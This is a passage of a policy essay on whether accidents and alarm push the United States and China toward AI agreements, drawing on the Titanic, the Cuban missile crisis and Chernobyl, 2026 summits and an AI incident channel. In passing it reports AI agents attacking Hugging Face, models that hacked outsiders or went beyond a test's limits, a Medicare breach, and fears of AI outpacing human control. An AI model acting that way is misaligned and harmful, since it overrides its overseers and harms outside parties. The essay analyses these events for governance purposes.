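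A penalty brings a country into an agreement only if joining ends the penalty. Suppose that China loses 3 and gains 1 from restraint, and loses 4 from the chip controls. If the controls end when China agrees, it loses 2 by agreeing and 4 by refusing, so it agrees. If the same controls continue whether or not it agrees, it loses 6 by agreeing and 4 by refusing, so it refuses.

The new rule is of the second kind. It sorts companies by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards faces the same limits as a careless one. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to protect sensitive American technology and national security (BIS, 2026). The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, exempted even nonmembers that could prove they kept to its limits.

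An earlier American rule was slightly closer to Montreal's. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration offered the best chips and models to companies and places that accepted certain safety and security terms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The offer excluded China, and allies given less favorable terms objected. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed most of it. In June 2026, members of Pax Silica and other countries signed a declaration in favor of growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The partnership thus rewards countries for aligning with the United States and, if anything, encourages them to regulate less.

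Someone who wants the United States to win the race could answer that the controls should stay in place whatever China promises. A longer American lead leaves more time for safety work, and chips sold to China under an agreement would still help it if the agreement collapsed. This worry is reasonable, so the exchange would have to go in small steps. For example, the United States could license a limited number of chips for an inspected Chinese data center, then license more if both sides kept their word for a year.

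The same officials would find it difficult to try to win the race and reach an agreement at the same time. To win, they would keep the terms of access to American chips vague and tighten them whenever China caught up, but to get an agreement, they would have to state in advance what China could do to have the controls lifted, and then lift them when it did. They would also have to act while American chips are still much better than Chinese ones, because offering access will not persuade China once it can make enough of its own.

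## Whether accidents and alarm bring governments to agree

American officials might bargain over chips more readily if they feared AI itself as much as they fear losing to China. According to the forcing-case argument, danger will eventually bring rival governments to that level of fear. The past offers a partial test. Governments signed important agreements soon after the *Titanic* sank, after the Cuban missile crisis and after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, but some far deadlier disasters led to no agreement.

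### The argument that a crisis must come first

In March 2026 the London policy institute Chatham House argued that binding global rules for frontier AI are close to impossible now and may become possible only after a crisis. Washington and the middle powers are reluctant, as described earlier, and China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis could change this for a while, because doing nothing would become too damaging and the people who usually block decisions would lose influence. Then attention would move elsewhere and the old interests would return.

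What governments achieve in that interval depends on four conditions:

- *Framing.* People have to see the event as a danger to many countries rather than one organization's mistake.
- *Authority.* Somebody with recognized expertise has to be able to make decisions quickly.
- *Pathways.* Governments need laws, forums or emergency procedures that already exist, because a crisis rarely creates them from nothing.
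- *Incentives.* Enough of the people involved have to gain from keeping the reform once the fear has passed.

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions. It hit every major economy at once, economists understood how one failing bank endangered others, and central banks could act immediately. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a stricter set of rules for banks.

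WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers for ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its cyber defenses, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a plan for doing so.

COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Governments still blamed each other and competed for vaccines. They later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Chatham House considers its most important guidance missing or nonbinding.

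Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare before an AI crisis. It proposes that they draft treaties in separable parts, agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks, give AI safety institutes formal emergency roles, build technical ways to shut down a model, and open private lines of communication between officials. An American-led draft on HFC refrigerants, for example, was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Countries that fail to prepare may have to accept rules that others wrote, as many poorer countries did after 2008.

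### The *Titanic* and the rules of 1912 to 1914

The *Titanic* hit an iceberg on April 14, 1912, and sank early the next morning. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard died. British rules treated all ships above 10,000 tons alike, so the *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, exceeded the lifeboat requirement with places for only 1,178 people. The crew of a nearby ship, the *Californian*, saw distress rockets but missed the radio calls because their only radio operator had gone to bed.

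Governments had agreed on many of the rules for ship radio before the *Titanic* sank. In 1906 delegates in Berlin adopted the SOS signal, priority for distress calls, and a duty for coastal stations to accept messages from any ship. This duty was a response to the Marconi company, which dominated ship radio and generally refused to exchange messages with users of rival equipment. The US Senate put off approving the Berlin agreement for more than five years, until April 3, 1912, twelve days before the sinking. A second radio conference was already due to open in London that June. It extended the duty to messages between ships and ended with a new convention on July 5.

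The disaster did less to bring about the convention than the dates alone suggest. It had a clearer effect on lifeboats and radio watches. In July 1912 the United States required larger passenger ships to carry two radio operators so that someone was always listening. Thirteen governments then signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on January 20, 1914. It covered only international voyages, and it required a lifeboat place for everyone aboard, radio on ships carrying 50 or more people, and a shared patrol to report icebergs in the North Atlantic.

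The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War broke out before then. Some governments applied parts of it at home, and the United States ran the ice patrol. Shipping had no general safety convention in force until 1933, when a successor took effect. Yet this agreement was easy to accept, because shipowners lost little by buying lifeboats if their competitors had to buy them too, and no navy had to give up a weapon.

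### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The two governments came close to war while their messages took hours to send, decode and translate. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He made the announcement over Radio Moscow because a broadcast was quicker than a diplomatic cable.

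On June 20, 1963, the two countries signed a memorandum setting up a direct link for use "in time of emergency". The hotline carried only text, not voice as the popular image of a red telephone suggests, and this reduced the danger of a hasty translation. An annex specified the route of the cable, a backup radio link through Tangier and the equipment at each end. Operators tested the line every hour. The editor of the American magazine *Parade* had campaigned for such a link since 1960, before the crisis.

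The memorandum did not require either leader to send messages, but the hotline was still useful. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading toward the fighting had been sent to help a damaged American ship.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 5, 1963, obliged the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating since 1958, and the Americans and British had presented a draft of a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

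The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's borders, so the treaty could ban those without inspections. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

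The crisis was only one cause of the treaty. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China and had reason to improve relations with the West. The fear that made a hotline attractive also gave the Soviet Union a reason to arm. It had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States when it backed down over Cuba, but by 1972 it had more land-based ones. The crisis cannot explain all of this buildup, because some of it was already under way.

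### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbors. Two days later a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish scientists worked out that the fallout had come from the Soviet Union. Its government announced the accident that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it took effect in October. If radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, the country where the accident happened must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply data that helps others protect themselves. A companion convention covers emergency assistance.

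The negotiators could work quickly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines in 1985 on what governments should report, prepared after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1986 governments made much of this guidance binding. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, supported an international warning system within three weeks of the explosion.

The early notification convention has no penalties, and it lets governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. It also covers only what a country must do after an accident. Governments did not agree on a convention about the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and that one relies on national reports and criticism from other members.

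Even under the convention's duty to warn, a government can deny that an accident happened. In autumn 2017 monitors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The amounts outside Russia were too small to hurt anyone, so the convention may not have applied, but Russia had the most information and also decided whether to share it.

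### Disasters that led to nothing

All three of these histories end in an agreement, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 200 serious disasters lead to 10 treaties, and that governments sign 2 more without any disaster. Ten of the 12 treaties, or 83%, followed a disaster, but only 5% of the disasters led to a treaty. A historian who started from the treaties would conclude that disasters bring governments together, even though in this example they rarely do. Chatham House reduces this problem by including COVID-19 among its cases, and it also mentions the weak response to climate change, but three case studies cannot show how often a crisis leads to an agreement.

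It helps to look at where the process breaks down. Between a disaster and a working agreement, governments have to get through several steps, and at least one disaster has failed at each:

| What has to happen | A case in which it did not |
|---|---|
| Other countries learn of the disaster | A nuclear waste tank exploded in the Urals in 1957, and the Soviet government kept it secret for three decades |
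| Governments agree on the cause | They still dispute the origin of COVID-19 |
| Influential governments fear the same harm | The ferry *Doña Paz* sank in the Philippines in 1987, killing about 4,000 people |
| Some institution can act | No international body had the authority to respond to WannaCry |
| Governments accept a duty | After the 2011 Fukushima accident, they rejected a binding Swiss proposal on reactor safety and adopted a nonbinding declaration |
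| The agreement takes effect | War stopped the 1914 convention on safety at sea |

If each of the six steps independently had a 70% chance of success, only 12% of disasters would lead to a working agreement. If preparing a forum and a finished draft in advance raised the chances for the fourth and fifth steps to 95%, the share would rise to 22%, so most disasters would still not lead to one.

Nine months before the *Doña Paz* sank, the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium on its way to England, killing 193 people. By April 1988 governments had amended the international safety rules to require lights that warn when a ship's doors are open. The *Doña Paz* disaster killed about twenty times as many people, but the ship was on a domestic voyage, which those rules did not cover, and the victims were mostly Filipinos. Governments' response depended much more on whose citizens had died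 and which rules already applied than on the number of deaths.

A disaster is not always necessary either. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. They negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in response to a forecast that nuclear weapons would spread, and the Montreal Protocol in response to atmospheric damage that almost nobody had yet felt. In all these cases, some of the governments able to cause the harm saw an advantage in stopping it.

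### Why an AI crisis could turn out differently

Governments can learn from a crisis only if they survive it and can still act. After the *Titanic* sank and the Chernobyl reactor exploded, people still controlled other ships and reactors. If the first AI accident large enough to frighten governments were a complete loss of control, they might have no chance to negotiate afterward.

How likely this is depends partly on how much harm it takes to move them. Suppose that governments act only after damage of at least A, and that nobody can recover from damage above R. Suppose also that damage follows a power law, in which the share of accidents larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The chance that the first accident big enough to move governments is also too big to recover from is then

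(A/R)^α.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable damage is 100 times what moves governments | 1% | 10% |
| It is 10 times what moves governments | 10% | 32% |

Nobody knows the right α for AI, and accidents may not follow a power law. The formula also assumes that the danger stays constant, whereas AI systems are becoming more capable while governments wait. The formula still shows why it is much safer to rely on a smaller accident or a credible warning than on a catastrophe. Any preparation that leads governments to act after less damage reduces the chance that they learn too late.

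AI accidents may also be harder to explain than shipwrecks. In November 2026, an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. Any country can measure radioactive fallout for itself, but the evidence about an AI agent may exist only in its developer's records, and a rival government would have little reason to believe a summary of them.

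People who agree about what happened can still draw opposite lessons from it. In July, for example, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the chief executives involved spoke to the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman asked for shared rules. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face said his team had fought the attack with an open model from China because the safeguards on closed American models had stopped it from using them for defense. He considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

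An alarming event can also speed up the race. After the November talks with China, AsiaOne reported, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A government that blames its rival for an accident will want better AI, and even one that blames nobody may decide it needs stronger systems for defense. The race is most likely to speed up when the harm falls mainly on one side, which is why Chatham House expects more cooperation after a crisis that hurts all the major powers equally.

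### The diplomacy of 2026

The summer's accidents affected developers in both countries. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Kimi-K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, among those that hacked outsiders or went beyond the limits of a test. The damage was small, so what followed shows how governments respond to alarm rather than to disaster.

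Governments' responses to accidents and alarm are easy to overrate unless three kinds of result are kept separate. A statement announces what a government favors. A channel lets governments exchange information if they choose to. An obligation commits a government to do something, so that others can object if it does not.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Roytburg reports that the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement.

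In public, however, Trump wrote on September 24 that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

At the summit, the two countries then agreed to set up a dialogue and a separate line for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round by November. China's government confirmed both channels in almost the same words. The White House had said both sides would call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text, which appears in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". CBS News reported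 that the governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that the summit had brought no major breakthrough.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Other leaders wanted more, and by September 28 a group of heads of state had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026), which demanded immediate limits on using AI to improve AI.

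On November 10 Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the two governments agreed on how to assess models, they would have part of the shared way of measuring models that any later limit would need.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for joint work on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries. *US, China Leaders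 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes an agreement on guardrails but doesn't specify any.

Bessent gave the most specific account, but even he described the understanding on military AI in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. An AI system that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack would break the first version but could satisfy the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen points out, so the public cannot tell which version they meant. Two years earlier, in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

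### Britain's warning and the Manchester Compact

On November 30 Britain published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the directors of the government body that tests frontier models. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

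The institute works with developers' models but sells none, so its warning is more credible than a company's or a campaigner's. It is still a prediction, and the directors were open about their doubt.

Burnham proposed that the G20 agree on a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four principles:

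1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles could become obligations fairly easily. A government could set a deadline for reporting and say which experts must have access. A pending British cyber security bill would similarly require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The first principle is harder to turn into a rule, because nobody has a reliable test of whether people could stop a very capable system. None of the four principles mentions the speed of development, although the letter's main concern is that AI's abilities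 may grow faster than people's ability to control it.

Alarm can change what leaders talk about within months, even without a catastrophe. Burnham said that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December 2026, and he offered its expertise to other countries. Chatham House had recommended similar preparation in March, when it still described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers. In November, Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since he took office in July.

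### The incident channel beside the hotline and the convention

The US-China incident channel resembles the Cold War "red telephone" in form, and according to Berkowitz, some people have compared the two. But the channel's purpose is to warn another country about an accident, which is closer to the purpose of the Chernobyl convention.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | US-China AI incident channel, 2026 |
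|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | Treaty open to all countries | Matching announcements by two governments |
| What calls for a message | An emergency, as either leader sees it | A release that may harm people across a border | Not publicly defined |
| Duty to send one | No | Yes, immediately | None announced |
| What it must contain | Nothing in particular | Time, place and nature of the accident, then further data | Not announced |
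| Who could find out anyway | Intelligence agencies, in part | Anyone with a radiation monitor | Mainly the developer and its victims |

Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Neither government has said publicly who would run such a channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

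The governments can settle these details, but a hotline also depends on each government learning of incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev knew where most of their own missiles were, whereas today the American government may not know what an American company's agents have done. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and another 30 to tell Australia, so even a perfect hotline between the two governments could have gone unused for 84 days. Rules requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own governments would improve the hotline more than better equipment would.

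A government that does know must also want to send the warning. Let C be the damage from admitting an accident, L the extra damage if others discover that it hid one, and q the chance that they do. Reporting is the better choice when

q × L > C.

If L is three times C, the chance of discovery, q, has to be above one in three. After Chernobyl, q was close to 1, because the fallout set off alarms in Sweden within two days. But an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave no sign of who sent it. Warnings about AI can also reveal what a secret model can do, which raises C. The channel is therefore most likely to carry news of accidents that the other side would soon discover anyway, or that have grown too large for one country to contain. Hearing about those a few days sooner would still be useful.

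### Two readings of the same year

Before the September summit, Welch advised low expectations but thought talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it. On a hopeful reading, they have begun to, since they set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel within months of the first alarming accidents, despite disagreeing about almost everything else. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was also a modest step, and the test ban followed less than seven weeks later. Officials who have already argued about what counts as an incident would lose less time in a real emergency.

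The 1963 hotline came before the test ban but did not lead to it. The same governments had been negotiating the ban for five years, and they had a draft, a way to detect violations from outside, and a kind of testing they were willing to give up. The United States and China have no comparable draft for AI. Amodei told the Security Council that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alert system, his last step, which requires the least of them.

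Skeptics can also point to how little either government has given up. Euronews reported Trump's rejection of global regulation on the day of the Shenzhen talks, and in September the G20's ministers had put national sovereignty first. China has also been gathering supporters. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of the founders, warned the Security Council against using safety to justify denying countries technology. Skeptics can conclude that everyone is able to endorse human control because the phrase doesn't require anyone to stop.

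The skeptical reading describes the results of 2026 better, since neither Washington nor Beijing accepted a new obligation to the other on AI. The hopeful reading may still be right about how those results could be used. In 1985 the guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents were voluntary and attracted little notice, but a year later negotiators took most of a treaty from them. For the incident channel to help in the same way, the two governments would have to write down, before an emergency, what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and what to include.
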